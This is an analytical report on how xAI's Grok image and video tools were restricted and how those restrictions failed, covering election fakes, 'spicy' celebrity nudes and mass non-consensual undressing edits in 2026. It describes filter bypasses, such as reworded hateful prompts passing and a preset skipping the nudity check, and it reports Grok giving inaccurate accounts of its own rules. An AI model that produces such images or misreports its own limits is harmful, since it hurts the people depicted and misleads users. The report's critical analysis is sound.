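# Restrictions on Grok's image and video generation, from the 2024 Flux launch to "spicy" mode

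## How image generators are restricted, and what Grok allowed in August 2024

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023. It runs inside X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk bought in 2022. In its first months, Grok produced only text. In August 2024, it gained an image generator with far fewer restrictions than its main rivals. A year later, it gained a video tool, Grok Imagine, with a "spicy" setting for sexually suggestive or nude content.

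xAI merged with X Corp., the operator of X, in March 2025, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026. The company became SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, that October. This report uses the name xAI throughout because the company still had that name during most of the events that follow.

### The layers of restriction

A guardrail is any software or written rule that stops a generator from producing or spreading unwanted content. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Bloomberg (2024) that a company can place guardrails on an image generator at three points: the training, the text that goes in and the image that comes out. Mainstream tools usually have them in at least two. A commercial product has further points of control before and after these. The first is access, which a company can limit to paying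 customers, adults or certain countries. This restricts who can make pictures but doesn't change what the pictures show.

A prompt filter can check the words of a request before an image is generated. Adobe's generator Firefly blocks terms such as "guns" and "cocaine". Midjourney, a small company with a reputation for looser rules, said in March 2024 that it would refuse any request to picture Joe Biden or Donald Trump until the US election was over. Word lists block harmless requests along with harmful ones, and they miss harmful requests that use unexpected wording.

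When an image generator is built into a chatbot, the chatbot's language model can refuse a request, pass it on or rewrite it. OpenAI's DALL-E expands a request for a picture of a nurse into a longer description, including clothing and demeanor, and shows the user the expanded text. Google's Gemini added qualifiers such as "nurse, male" and "nurse, female" to make its pictures more diverse, but Google did not tell users.

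The rewritten request then reaches the image model, whose training limits what it can draw. The developers of FLUX.1, the model behind Grok's first images, trained it to remove noise from compressed images paired with text. The DeepLearning.AI article *Out of the Black Forest* explains that the model makes a new picture by starting from pure noise, removing it in steps guided by the user's words, and passing the result to a decoder that renders the visible image. No step checks whether the picture is lawful or whether the scene ever took place. The model draws a politician well only if its training data included enough pictures of that politician. A developer can therefore restrict a model by choosing its data, as Adobe did when it trained Firefly largely on its own stock photographs, which kept out most logos and protected characters.

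An output filter examines the finished picture and can blur or block it, even if the text prompt looked harmless. OpenAI's technical documentation for DALL-E describes one block on images that its software classifies as "racy" and another on images of public figures.

Labels and watermarks identify where a picture came from, but they don't prevent anyone from making or sharing it. OpenAI adds an identifying watermark to its images, as The Verge's Robertson noted in *X’s new AI image generator will make anything*. After publication, a platform can delete a post, suspend an account or make the material harder to find. X had used that last option before Grok could generate images. When sexual deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, videos or recordings of real people) of Taylor Swift spread across the network, X eventually blocked searches for her name.

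When a company licenses an image model, the supplier provides only the model's training and some terms of use. The terms for FLUX.1 forbade users to present an output as "an actual photograph of a real event", as NPR reported in *X's chatbot can now generate AI images* (2024), and other rules barred the spread of child exploitation material and images meant to harm people. Bloomberg called these rules "barebones" and noted that it was up to users to follow them. Musk's companies were responsible for every other decision, from who could use the generator to what happened to a picture once it was on X.

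### The launch of 13 August 2024

Black Forest Labs (2024), the German startup that supplied Grok's image generator, announced its launch on 1 August with $31 million in seed funding and argued that widely accessible models increase transparency and trust. Metz (2024) reports in *This tiny startup is helping Musk's Grok with image generation* that its founding team included many of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion, an earlier open image generator. The company released its model, FLUX.1, in three versions. It sold the best one as an online service, offered the second for download for non-commercial use, and released the fastest under a license that lets anyone use it for any purpose.

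Twelve days later, xAI's *Grok-2 Beta Release* (2024) described the image generator in one sentence, which said the company was "experimenting" with FLUX.1 "to expand Grok's capabilities on 𝕏". xAI did not say which version of FLUX.1 it was using or state any limits on what users could make. Subscribers to X's Premium and Premium+ plans got access, and Musk advertised the price as "only $8/month". Posts about Grok on X peaked two days after the launch, at 166,000 in a day.

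Reporters began testing it at once. Robertson got a recognizable Donald Trump in a Nazi-style uniform, a smiling Barack Obama holding a knife near Joe Biden's throat, Taylor Swift in lingerie, and Mickey Mouse with a cigarette and a MAGA hat. Grok refused only one of The Verge's requests, for "a naked woman". The Guardian obtained pictures of Kamala Harris, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Swift in lingerie, according to Axios' *Musk's Grok bot generates AI images with few limits*. Axios added that users were generating images of copyrighted characters such as the Simpsons "with ease". But it also cited Business Insider's finding that prompts about robbing a bank, kidnapping someone, drunk driving or breaking into the Capitol did not produce pictures of those crimes.

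*Elon Musk touts uncensored AI images on X's chatbot* (Goldman, 2024), published in Fortune, describes a different kind of limit, in which Grok returned a tamer image than the one requested. Several requests for a nude image of Swift each produced a modest, clothed picture that Grok described as "Taylor Swift in a professional setting". A request for Harris as a Nazi produced Harris in a pantsuit and pearls. The caption on the Swift pictures suggests that the chatbot had rewritten the request before passing it to FLUX.1, although nobody outside the company could check. Grok would not depict Harris in handcuffs, but it did depict Obama in a coffin and Biden on his knees before Trump.

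The limits also changed from day to day. On Wednesday 14 August users posted nude images that they said Grok had made, but NPR could not reproduce them on Thursday. That day Grok declined to draw a Ku Klux Klan member with a gun but agreed to draw a Nazi and a member of the Proud Boys, a far-right group. By Friday it had stopped drawing people with guns, at least when users asked in plain words. About a week after the launch Bloomberg saw more refusals of gore, but there too rewording the request often worked. The changes look like patches to a prompt filter or to the chatbot's instructions, made as embarrassing examples came in. X did not answer questions about its rules and Black Forest Labs did not comment, so it is unclear which of them made the changes.

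Grok's descriptions of its own limits were unreliable. When The Verge asked about them, its answer was that it avoided pornographic, excessively violent or hateful images, was cautious with copyrighted characters, and would not make deepfakes intended to mislead. Most of the pictures above break one of these stated limits, and the policies changed when The Verge repeated the question. Robertson's reading is that a chatbot composes a likely-sounding answer about its rules in the same way as it answers anything else. That reading is better than Cyber Daily's, which took the list at face value and wrote that Grok had "stringent guidelines" against such images. Similarly, when NPR asked why Grok would not depict an armed Klansman, it received an answer full of jokes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

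One of NPR's test images shows how few safeguards Grok had against political fakes. The reporters asked for an image resembling security-camera footage of people stuffing ballots into drop boxes, a scene central to a debunked story about the 2020 election. Access required only a paid account. Grok passed the request to FLUX.1, which generated the scene with some garbled text and odd lighting, and no filter blocked the prompt or the image. Eddie Perez, a former information integrity director at Twitter, told NPR that anyone with graphic design tools could clean up the visible flaws. Cyber Daily reported that Grok's pictures carried no tag identifying them as AI-made. If a user had then posted the picture on X, the only remaining safeguard would have been the platform's policy against manipulated media that may deceive people and lead to harm. ChatGPT Plus, given the same prompt, answered that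 it could not create an image that might be taken as promoting election fraud.

### Tests with election prompts

Two organizations tested more than single examples that month. NewsGuard, a company that tracks online misinformation, took 20 prompts from a database of false news stories and gave each of them to Grok, Midjourney and DALL-E 3 (Brewster and Rubinson, 2024, *Grok AI's New Image Generator Is a Willing Misinformation Superspreader*).

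| Prompts | Grok | Midjourney | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | made the image | declined | declined |
| 7 | made the image | made the image | declined |
| 2 | made the image | made the image | made the image |
| 4 | declined | declined | declined |
| Images made, of 20 | 16 | 9 | 2 |

A ban on named politicians, one of the simplest rules a company can put in a prompt filter, accounts for nearly all of the difference between Grok and Midjourney. Only Grok accepted seven of the prompts, and six of those name a politician: Trump in three, and Biden, Harris and the French president Emmanuel Macron in one each. None of the seven prompts that Midjourney also accepted names one. Midjourney accepted prompts for invented events without famous people, such as masked men stealing ballot boxes in Venezuela, as readily as Grok did, and only DALL-E was more restrictive.

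Grok's four refusals followed no obvious rule. It refused to show the Chinese president Xi Jinping having a stroke, saying it did not make images about anyone's health, yet it produced an image of Biden in hospice care. Twenty prompts is also a small sample, and because NewsGuard chose them from known falsehoods, the 80% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. Some of the images would not have fooled anyone, such as a foreign birth certificate for Harris that contained unreadable words.

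The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, ran a larger test for its report *Grok AI* (2024). Its researchers wrote 60 prompts about the coming US election, and Grok rejected none of them, as The Independent reported in *X’s AI tool Grok lacks effective guardrails preventing election disinformation*. The prompts included requests for images of Trump sick in a hospital bed and a brawl inside a polling place, according to Business Insider. Grok drew Trump convincingly but struggled with Harris, Tim Walz and JD Vance. The researchers thought Grok might improve as more pictures of them circulated, which would mean the weakness was a result of its training rather than a deliberate safeguard.

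The same researchers tried 20 prompts for hateful images. Grok accepted only six in their original form, but it accepted all 20 after the researchers reworded them, and it produced hateful images for 16. So Grok had a weak check on hateful requests in August 2024, while the researchers found none on election requests.

Earlier in 2024, for *Fake Image Factories*, the Center had run 40 election prompts through four of Grok's rivals: Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator. They produced election disinformation in 41% of the 160 attempts, even though all four had policies against misleading content. This figure is not exactly comparable with Grok's, which counts accepted prompts rather than misleading images, but the other companies were at least trying to refuse and often succeeded.

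### The case for loose restrictions, and against

Musk defended Grok as "the most fun AI in the world!" and said the tool let people "have some fun". Goldman quoted an admirer who praised him for protecting freedom of speech "for humans and machines alike". This defense came from a grievance about Gemini. In early 2024 Google had paused Gemini's pictures of people after its hidden qualifiers produced, among other things, Black versions of America's founding fathers. Musk called the results "anti-civilizational". People who shared that view saw Gemini as proof that a restriction can distort the truth as badly as a fake does, and that users may never learn of it. The newsletter From the New World reported that Anjney Midha, an investor on the board of Black Forest Labs, publicly contrasted Grok's pictures with Gemini's.

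A better argument than fun is that mockery of the powerful is an old and protected form of speech, and strict filters suppress a good deal of it. DALL-E refused even mild satire, such as an image of Trump asleep in a chair at the Republican convention. Tiffany Li, a law professor at the University of San Francisco, told Metz that making parody images of public leaders is "a protected first amendment right", though Li also found it problematic that false information had spread so widely. Defenders could add that Grok introduced no new capability. Fabian Offert, who studies visual AI at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Bloomberg that unrestricted models had existed before, and anyone with some technical skill could already run one at home.

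Critics responded to that last point by noting that Grok was built into X. Jack Brewster of NewsGuard argued that putting the generator in one of the world's most widely used social networks amounts to suggesting that users share what they make, however offensive. Grok users didn't have to install a model or find an audience, as someone running an open model at home would. Fake pictures of Trump and Harris made with Grok passed a million views on X within the month. Alejandra Caraballo of Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic called the release "one of the most reckless and irresponsible AI implementations I've ever seen", and Perez asked why anyone would launch such a tool two and a half months before a presidential election. Lawyers also raised a commercial concern, with Jane Bambauer of the University of Florida telling NPR that copies of copyrighted characters could get X in trouble.

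The free-expression case holds up well for obvious satire. It is much weaker for fake security footage of a crime, which works only if viewers think it is real, and it barely supports lingerie pictures of women who never agreed to them. It also doesn't explain why Grok would draw a Nazi on request but not a Klansman, or Obama in a coffin but not Harris in handcuffs. These refusals fit a product that was released early and gained rules as complaints arrived.

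### From Flux to Aurora

The arrangement with Black Forest Labs did not last long. Engadget's *Grok's new 'Aurora' image generator is back* reported that some users found a new option in Grok's menu, "Grok 2 + Aurora (beta)", on 7 December 2024, but that it had gone and Flux was back by the next afternoon. Musk described Aurora as "our internal image generation system". xAI officially launched it on 9 December with *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024), which promised a rollout to all X users within a week. Unlike FLUX.1, Aurora builds a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from what came before, much as a language model predicts the next word. xAI trained it on "billions of examples from the internet".

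xAI's announcement contains nothing about restrictions, and press reports suggest that little had changed since August. Nudity was apparently the only thing Aurora would not show during its brief first appearance, according to TechRadar's *Grok accidentally releases a new AI image maker for a little while*. xAI even used its rivals' caution as advertising. One comparison in its launch material, which The Decoder described in *xAI's Aurora image model becomes official, built from scratch* (2024), set Aurora's portrait of Musk beside the refusals that Google's Imagen and OpenAI's DALL-E had returned for the same request.

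With Aurora, xAI controlled the training data as well as the filters, so it could no longer hold a supplier responsible for what the model had learned. By April 2025 xAI had stopped working with Black Forest Labs, Sifted reported. In December 2024 xAI also began offering a new version of Grok-2 to all X users for free, with higher usage limits for those who paid. The company had announced that Aurora could edit pictures that users supplied, and Grok gained that feature in March 2025. Users could then start from a photograph of someone they knew, whereas FLUX.1 could depict real people only if they were famous enough to be in its training data.

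## Grok Imagine, its "spicy" setting and the Taylor Swift videos

xAI added video generation to Grok four months after image editing. TIME (2025) reported on 30 July 2025 that the new feature, Grok Imagine, would make six-second clips with sound. Musk shared a thread of sample videos by Mati Roy, an xAI employee, which X had labeled as adult content. Days before the launch, Roy also wrote that "Grok Imagine videos have a spicy mode that can do nudity" and that the tool would make realistic videos of people. Both posts had disappeared by 5 August, according to PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025).

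### From a sentence to a video

In Imagine, the user typed or spoke a description, and Grok returned a feed of still images. To animate one, the user opened it, tapped "make video" and chose one of four presets: Custom, Normal, Fun or Spicy. Free Press Journal reported that Spicy came with a one-line request not to make anything "that violates local laws and morals". Unlike Google's Veo, Imagine could not turn text directly into video, according to *xAI’s new Grok image and video generator has a ‘spicy’ mode*. Every clip therefore started from a finished picture, which gave xAI an extra place to check who and what was in it.

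Users could also upload their own pictures, but EPIC (2025), a US privacy group, said that xAI did not offer Spicy for uploaded photos, and that the preset appeared only when the user had turned on a setting for "not safe for work" (NSFW) content. There is little evidence that Spicy was available for uploads. The caption on an early screenshot of a Spicy video mentioned an "uploaded image", but the user who posted the video had called the woman in it "this AI model". The limit on uploads mattered because it mostly restricted spicy videos of real people to those famous enough for Grok to draw from a name.

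Press reports disagree about the launch date. India TV (2025) gave it as 28 July, Mashable (2025) as the weekend of 2 August, and Ars Technica's *Grok generates fake Taylor Swift nudes without being asked* (2025) as Tuesday 5 August. A staggered release probably explains the differences, since xAI employees and selected influencers had early versions. The best-supported date for the release to paying customers is Monday 4 August. Consumer Federation of America (2025) gave that date in a letter asking the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate, and Musk's usage figures start on the same day.

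Access required a SuperGrok subscription, at $30 a month, or X's Premium+ plan. Tom's Guide's *Grok launches AI image generator with a NSFW 'spicy mode'* listed Premium+ at $84 a year, but that looks like the price of X's cheaper Premium plan, which had cost $8 a month in 2024. At first, users could make videos only in the iPhone app, while Android users with early access could make still images.

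The clips ran for six seconds. Several outlets reported 15, including Cyber Daily's *Grok’s new AI image generator can make NSFW content* (2025), but Musk's demonstration in that article lasted six. Ars Technica wrote that the presets turned pictures "into video clips in 15 seconds", which may mean that Grok took 15 seconds to make a clip. A later version, Imagine 1.0, allowed 15-second clips for developers and ten-second clips in the apps, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*.

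Musk's figure of 34 million comes from a post of 5 August, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Imagine Slammed for Creating Taylor Swift Deepfakes*, in which he counted 14 million images the day before and over 20 million that day. A single prompt could return more than 30 images, so 34 million might represent little more than a million prompts. The total covers only images, and Musk gave no figure for Spicy videos.

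### The Verge's test

UK-based reporter Jess Weatherbed described her first try at the video tool in The Verge's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025). The Verge had chosen Swift deliberately. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of her had spread across X, and one post drew more than 47 million views before it came down. X said then that it had a "zero-tolerance policy" toward such content. Weatherbed told BBC News, for *Elon Musk's AI accused of making explicit AI Taylor Swift videos*, that the team assumed Swift "would be first on the list" if xAI protected any celebrity. This makes her a better test of xAI's protections than a random star.

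Weatherbed began with a new Apple account and a paid subscription. Payment was the only barrier at this point; the app had not asked her age when she downloaded it.

She typed "Taylor Swift celebrating Coachella with the boys", a reference to the Californian music festival. The prompt contained no sexual words, so a filter for such words would not have caught it. A block on the names of public figures would have stopped the request, and Mashable noted that OpenAI used one for both images and videos. Either xAI had no such block or its block did not cover Swift.

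Grok returned more than 30 pictures, several of which already showed Swift in revealing clothes. Weatherbed found the likeness imperfect but recognizable. xAI could have prevented this by leaving celebrities out of the training data or by filtering outputs for famous faces, but it had evidently done neither in a way that protected Swift.

From the feed she opened a picture of Swift in a silver skirt and halter top. The picture contained no nudity for a filter to block, but the app could have withheld the Spicy preset because the prompt had named a real person. Mashable found that the app removed the Spicy option for some types of images, so xAI already had a control of this kind, but the app still offered the option for the picture of Swift.

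When Weatherbed selected Spicy, the app asked for her year of birth but required no proof, and it did not ask again. Since late July, UK law had required platforms that show explicit images to verify ages by methods that are "technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair". Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, told BBC News that the law covers sites and apps with AI tools that can generate pornography. Asking users to type a year of birth does not come close to meeting that standard. Even a perfect age check would not have protected Swift, because Weatherbed is an adult and would have passed it.

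The app then produced a video in which Swift took off her clothes and danced topless. Imagine had a filter for finished clips, since other testers got a "video moderated" message, but this last safeguard let the clip through. The Verge added a censor bar before publishing it. Weatherbed's account ends with the finished clip, so X's rules on what users may post did not apply. BBC News could not independently verify the result, but another outlet got similar results within hours.

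### Did anyone ask for nudity?

Weatherbed never typed a request for nudity, but she chose a setting meant for sexual content and applied it to a picture of a named real person. Tapping a preset is an instruction, just as typing a prompt is. Ars Technica therefore went too far when its headline said Grok made the nudes "without being asked", as did BBC News when it wrote that the tool made them "without prompting". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1165* uses the more accurate phrase "without explicit prompting".

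The stronger wording has some merit, though. "Spicy" is vague, and a user could reasonably expect it to mean flirtatious. Some of Weatherbed's other clips showed only Swift swaying or gesturing at her clothes, but in several others she removed most of them. The software determined how explicit each clip was after the user selected the preset. xAI also set the preset's instructions to the model, so the sexual part of the instruction came from the company, not the user. That fits poorly with the database's automatic classification of the harm as unintentional, since xAI intended the mode to be able to produce nudity, although it may not have intended nude videos of Swift.

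### Other celebrities

Several hours after The Verge's story appeared, Deadline found that xAI had still not added any protection. Its reporters used neutral prompts that put actors on a red carpet, including some who had publicly criticized generative AI, according to Deadline's *"Spicy" Deepfakes of Stars Like Taylor Swift and Scarlett Johansson* (2025). The first attempt with Scarlett Johansson ended in a "Video moderated" message. Other pictures from the same prompt went through, and the "spicy" preset made her expose her underwear, according to InsideHook's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Now Generating Deepfake Nudes of Celebrities*. Deadline got similar videos of four other actresses, though some looked little like them. Timothée Chalamet and Nicolas Cage appeared shirtless.

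Gizmodo found the same difference between women and men. According to *From Taylor to Scarlett* (Ticong, 2025), Gizmodo's prompts about women often led to topless or fully nude videos, including videos of Melania Trump and Martha Washington, who died in 1802. Musk, Jeff Bezos and Barack Obama were shown shirtless at most. Some of the attempts with women came back blurred or with the moderation message.

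Two outlets found this gap separately, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Training on more sexual images of women than of men would produce it, as would preset instructions written with women in mind. Outside tests cannot distinguish between these causes. The gap did not last. In early 2026, a Verge reporter found that Grok would still undress men after it had apparently stopped undressing women, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.

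Not every tester got nudity. Mashable saw plenty of suggestive material but nothing that showed "actual nudity, kissing, or sexual acts". According to LatestLY, TechCrunch found that many of its requests came back "blurred and moderated" while others produced semi-nude images. PetaPixel described nudity as "slightly tricky" for users to get. These accounts are compatible with The Verge's because the same preset gave different results from one picture to the next. Given this variation, nobody can say how often Spicy led to nudity, or whether Weatherbed's getting it on her first attempt was typical.

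### Where the filters probably sat

Imagine did refuse some requests. Weatherbed reported most of the results below, Ars Technica the one about Swift's weight, and TechCrunch the one about Trump.

| What the user did | What Imagine returned |
|---|---|
| Typed a request for a nude picture of Swift or of people in general | Blank squares |
| Typed a request to make Swift look overweight | Apparently a refusal |
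| Typed a request for a pregnant Donald Trump | A refusal |
| Typed a harmless scene with Swift | More than 30 pictures |
| Chose Spicy for pictures of Swift | Partial nudity in several clips, suggestive movement in others |
| Chose Spicy for pictures of children | Ordinary movement only |

xAI has not published the tool's design, so any account of where its filters sat is an inference from results like these. There was clearly a check on nudity at the stage that made still images. The blank squares could have come from a prompt filter that stopped the request, or from an output filter that withheld the finished pictures. In either case the preset avoided the check. Weatherbed's words were innocent and Swift was clothed in the still, so neither kind of filter would have found anything wrong. The sexual instruction arrived only at the second stage, and the user had not written it.

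That second stage must have had looser rules on nudity, because a filter that blocked all of it would have made Spicy pointless. The filter needed to distinguish real women from invented ones, which is harder because detecting nudity doesn't help. Weatherbed's results with children suggest that the video stage could respond to who was in a picture, at least by apparent age. Deadline's results suggest that the moderation judged each clip or picture separately, since a ban on Johansson's name or face should have stopped every attempt, not only the first.

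xAI probably checked still images strictly for nudity, checked video more loosely and erratically, and had no dependable check at either stage for whether an adult was a real person. The refusals involving Trump's pregnancy and Swift's weight suggest that xAI did have some rules about altering the bodies of famous people, but that these rules applied to typed text.

Ars Technica wrote that xAI could probably fix the fault with fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), but warned that Grok might struggle to tell lawful adult requests from illegal ones. xAI could also have used a cruder fix and switched off Spicy for every picture made from a prompt that named a real person. That would have covered Weatherbed's case, because the user had typed Swift's name into the same app a moment earlier. Hany Farid told Mashable there was "no technical reason" xAI could not put guardrails on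 both the input and the output, as other companies had.

When asked, Grok answered that its design could result in partly nude images of celebrities. But it cited The Verge's article as its source, so the answer is no better evidence about the design than Grok's 2024 descriptions of its own rules were.

xAI's first visible move was to let more people in. X had not commented on The Verge's findings when Ars Technica published its story, and Musk spent that day encouraging users to share what they had made. By 8 August the company had made Imagine free to all users on iPhone and Android, according to Çıtak (2025), in *xAI Grok Imagine is now free for all users*. InsideHook described the offer as lasting a few days, but Musk announced free worldwide access again on 16 August. Payment had been the first barrier in Weatherbed's test, and it was now gone. The age check did not make up for it: in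 January 2026 Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) still rated Grok's age verification as poor, in an app that Apple's store listed as suitable from the age of 13.

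## Image editing on X and the restrictions added in 2026

Spicy mode mostly put at risk people who were famous enough for Grok to draw from their name alone. Image editing extended that risk to anyone with a photo online.

### Edits as public replies

Users on X can prompt Grok by mentioning its account in a reply. The first reports that people were using it to undress women in other users' photographs came in May 2025, two months after Grok gained image editing. The practice became a mass trend in late December, when X released an editing feature more widely. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* dates that release to 29 December.

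Two days later, Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini, made with Grok. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reported 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before Musk's posts that day. The account produced more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

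Users could edit somebody's photograph on X by replying to it with one short instruction, such as "put her in a bikini". Grok's account then posted the altered picture in the same thread, often directly under the original post. Any picture that passed the output filter was therefore public at once, whereas in the Imagine app users chose separately whether to post a finished clip.

The older safeguards were poorly suited to these requests. Blocking celebrities' names doesn't help when the user writes only "her", nor does leaving famous faces out of the training data when the user supplies the photo. A nudity filter allows bikinis because they appear in many ordinary holiday photos. To catch these edits, the software would have to compare the new picture with the original or refuse requests to undress real people.

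*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the author of the original post. These figures include ordinary questions to the chatbot as well as image requests, which made up at least a quarter of the mentions, so the exact share of edits to strangers' photographs is unknown.

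Only 6% of the images in the same study showed public figures. Bouchaud inferred that most of the others showed regular users or minor influencers. In many of the cases involving minors, a teenager asked Grok for a harmless edit of her own photograph, and other users then asked underneath for sexual or degrading versions, which Grok produced. Grok also produced Nazi and Islamic State propaganda in response to plainly worded requests, which Bouchaud took as a sign that its prompt filtering was generally weak.

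### How many images

Published counts of the wave range from about a hundred to three million. Reuters tracked requests to Grok for ten minutes. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analyzed a day of Grok's posts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The other three counts used AI models to classify large collections of images.

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Result |
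|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Requests to put women in bikinis | Ten minutes on 2 January | 102 |
| Genevieve Oh | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | About 6,700 an hour |
| Bouchaud | Images of people in minimal attire | 25 December to 1 January | 53% of 20,000 images |
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualized images of women | 31 December to 8 January | At least 1.8 million (41%) |
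| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualized images of women, men or children | 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million (65%) |

Reuters counted requests, whether or not Grok complied, while the others counted finished images. Bouchaud had Google's Gemini model judge the clothing and apparent age of the people in each image, then checked 100 images by hand. The 20,000 images came from 8,500 users and mostly predate Musk's posts. Bouchaud makes no claim about images outside the collection.

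Conger and colleagues ran two models over 525,000 images from the first week of January. One identified pictures of women, the other classified whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection. They found that at least 41% of the images were sexual pictures of women. Applying that share to 4.4 million images gives at least 1.8 million.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted during the 11-day study period. The table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* lists 12,995 of them as sexualized, or 65%, which implies a total of about 3 million. Sampling error would typically change that estimate by no more than about 30,000 in either direction. The definition of "sexualized" affects the total far more. The Center counted anyone in revealing clothing,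 including swimwear, so a picture like Musk's of himself in a bikini would be in its total but not in the Times's.

The Center's estimate of 23,338 sexualized images on X that appeared to show children is less certain, because it is scaled up from only 101 such images. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and errors in judging age could widen that range. Bouchaud's manual check found 30 images of young or very young women and girls in minimal attire, in a collection of the same size from a slightly earlier period.

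Oh's figures differ from the Center's. The Center's total averages about 11,400 sexualized images an hour, well above Oh's 6,700, yet Oh put the sexualized share of Grok's images at 85%, according to TechSpot. Either Grok produced fewer images than average in those 24 hours, or Oh's collection missed many of the harmless images and some of the sexualized ones.

None of these counts measures consent. The Center did not look at the original photographs or the prompts, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* noted, so its total may include images of people who requested them and of people who do not exist. The headline of MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) therefore overstates what the data show. Still, even a small share of that total would be a very large number. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums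 for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to research that Conger and colleagues cite. The comparison is rough because a video takes more work than an edited photograph.

The totals also exclude what users made privately on Grok's website and app. AI Forensics examined about 800 items recovered from there and judged almost a tenth to be photorealistic sexual images of people who looked very young. That share can't be scaled up as the Center scaled its own, because AI Forensics had only the items it could recover.

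### Three restrictions in three months

X first restricted who could generate images. On 9 January, or 8 January according to the Times, Grok's account stopped making images for users who did not pay and sent them a link to subscribe. The number of images fell sharply. Subscribers could still ask for the same things as before, and non-paying users could still use X's "Edit image" feature and Grok's own website and app.

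On 14 January, X said it would no longer let anyone, including subscribers, prompt Grok's account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". It also promised to block such images in countries where they are illegal, PBS reported. The first measure must work through a prompt filter, an output filter or the chatbot's own instructions, but outsiders cannot tell which.

Tests on X found that Grok was producing fewer revealing images. Conger and colleagues reported that it then ignored most requests to put women in bikinis but still produced some other revealing outfits, which suggests that the rule covered particular garments rather than all sexualized edits. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January.

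Given those dates, the announcement of 14 January is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The restriction to paying subscribers was already in force, but on its own it would lower the share only if subscribers' requests differed from those of other users. X had probably tightened a filter before it announced the new rule.

xAI applied its strictest rule to Grok's public replies on X, and the improvement there did not extend to Grok's other services. NBC News found that users could still remove clothing from pictures of nonconsenting people in the standalone app, on the website and in the Grok tab inside X. AI Forensics got far more explicit results, including full nudity, from the website and app than from Grok's replies on X. On 19 January it was still finding Imagine pictures of people it suspected were minors, which it passed to French regulators.

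Reuters later tested whether Grok would make sexualized images of people after users said the subjects had not consented. It still did, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A filter that looks only for certain clothes or words could miss a statement about consent, but the chatbot's language model had the information it needed to refuse.

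The third restriction again limited access. By 19 March, xAI had restricted Imagine on the website and app to paying subscribers, reversing its August 2025 decision to make the tool free. This probably reduced casual use, but it did not change the tool for paying users.

In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) found explicit images and videos of celebrities and at least one politician among the public creations on Grok's website. The reporters examined hundreds of public links and found dozens of highly sexualized items, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Some were cartoonish and others looked like photographs.

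WIRED's links were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. A link that worked in June may also have led to a picture made before March, so the review is stronger evidence about what xAI was hosting than about what the March limit had stopped. The review appears to be the latest detailed public test. The News International reported that Ofcom disclosed further restrictions on Grok in October, but no one seems to have tested those independently yet.

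### Removal and reporting

X said that it removes illegal content, permanently suspends the accounts responsible and works with law enforcement. The removals were slow at first. Bouchaud found most of the material still online on 2 January. Of the 101 sexualized images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample, 29% were still on X on 15 January, a week after the sampling period ended. Users may have deleted some of the others, so the figure doesn't show how many images X removed.

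The images were hard to remove partly because there were so many. The Center estimated that Grok was posting about 190 sexualized images a minute, each in its own reply, and a woman who wanted one removed had to find it first. On 5 January, one woman wrote "Immediately delete this" under a picture of herself.

US companies that find child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearinghouse that passes the reports to police. NCMEC complained that most of xAI's reports lacked usable information. Police can use a report to find a suspect or a child only if it contains identifying information, so a large number of reports is weak evidence that the system works well.

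xAI points to results instead. In July 2026, in a lawsuit against one of its users, the company cited at least 244 arrests that its reports had helped bring about, according to Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes*. Both statements can be true. The arrests show that some reports were good enough to act on, and NCMEC's complaint was about the majority.

### Blocks and investigations outside the United States

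Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok between 10 and 16 January. All three had restored access by 1 February. Malaysia and the Philippines did so after the company announced or promised new safeguards.

In findings published in June 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that xAI had not built in adequate protections "from the very start". The commissioner had seen no evidence so far that the new restrictions worked. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a Ukrainian report, describes the findings as preliminary and a breach of federal privacy law as possible, while other accounts treat the breach as established.

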